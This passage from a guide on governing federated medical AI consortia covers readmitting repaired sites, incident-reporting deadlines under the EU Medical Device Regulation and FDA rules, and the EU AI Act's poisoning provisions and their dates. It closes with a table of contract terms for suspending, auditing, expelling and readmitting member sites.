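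To readmit a repaired site cautiously, the server could test its updates for several rounds without using them. If the site's corrected records pass an independent check and its updates no longer cause the fault, the server can include the updates again, at first with a low weight. A site with unusual patients will still produce unusual updates, so readmission should not depend on the site resembling the others.

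### Reporting duties in late 2026

Hospitals and manufacturers may have to report harm before they know its cause. Article 87 of the EU Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a serious incident if there is a reasonable possibility that their device caused it. They must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if it involves a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in health, and within 2 days if it is a serious public health threat.

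In the United States, Part 803 of the FDA's rules generally gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a dangerous malfunction. Hospitals have 10 working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. These rules cover medical devices, so they may not apply to a model used only for research. If the model is a device, the members need to know who its legal manufacturer is.

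Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on training data, which it calls data poisoning, or on pre-trained components, which it calls model poisoning. The term model poisoning has a broader meaning in federated learning research. Honest labelling errors fall under the act's separate rules on data quality.

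The act originally applied these requirements from 2 August 2026 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. A consortium should check the current consolidated text for the date that applies to its system. The act may not cover a bank's fraud detector, because its high-risk category for credit scoring exempts fraud detection.

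### What the contract should say

Bujotzek and colleagues recommend a separate contract with each site, partly because hospitals have their own rules for auditing software. To cover corrupted updates, each contract needs to settle the following points before training starts.

| Subject | What to agree |
|---|---|
| Suspension | Who can stop the model or leave out a site immediately, and for how long without a vote |
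| Audit | Who inspects local records, what they may see, and how soon the site must respond |
| Logs | What the server and each site keep, who can read it, and when they delete it |
| Expulsion | What evidence the members need, who decides, and how the accused site can reply or appeal |
| Return | Which tests a repaired site must pass, and who pays for them |

Suspending a site should be quick and easy to reverse, while expelling one should require findings from its records or logs. The contract should also protect a site that reports its own mistake. If the penalty for a mislabelled archive is expulsion, a data manager who discovers one has a reason to correct it without telling anyone, which would leave the other hospitals using the corrupted model.
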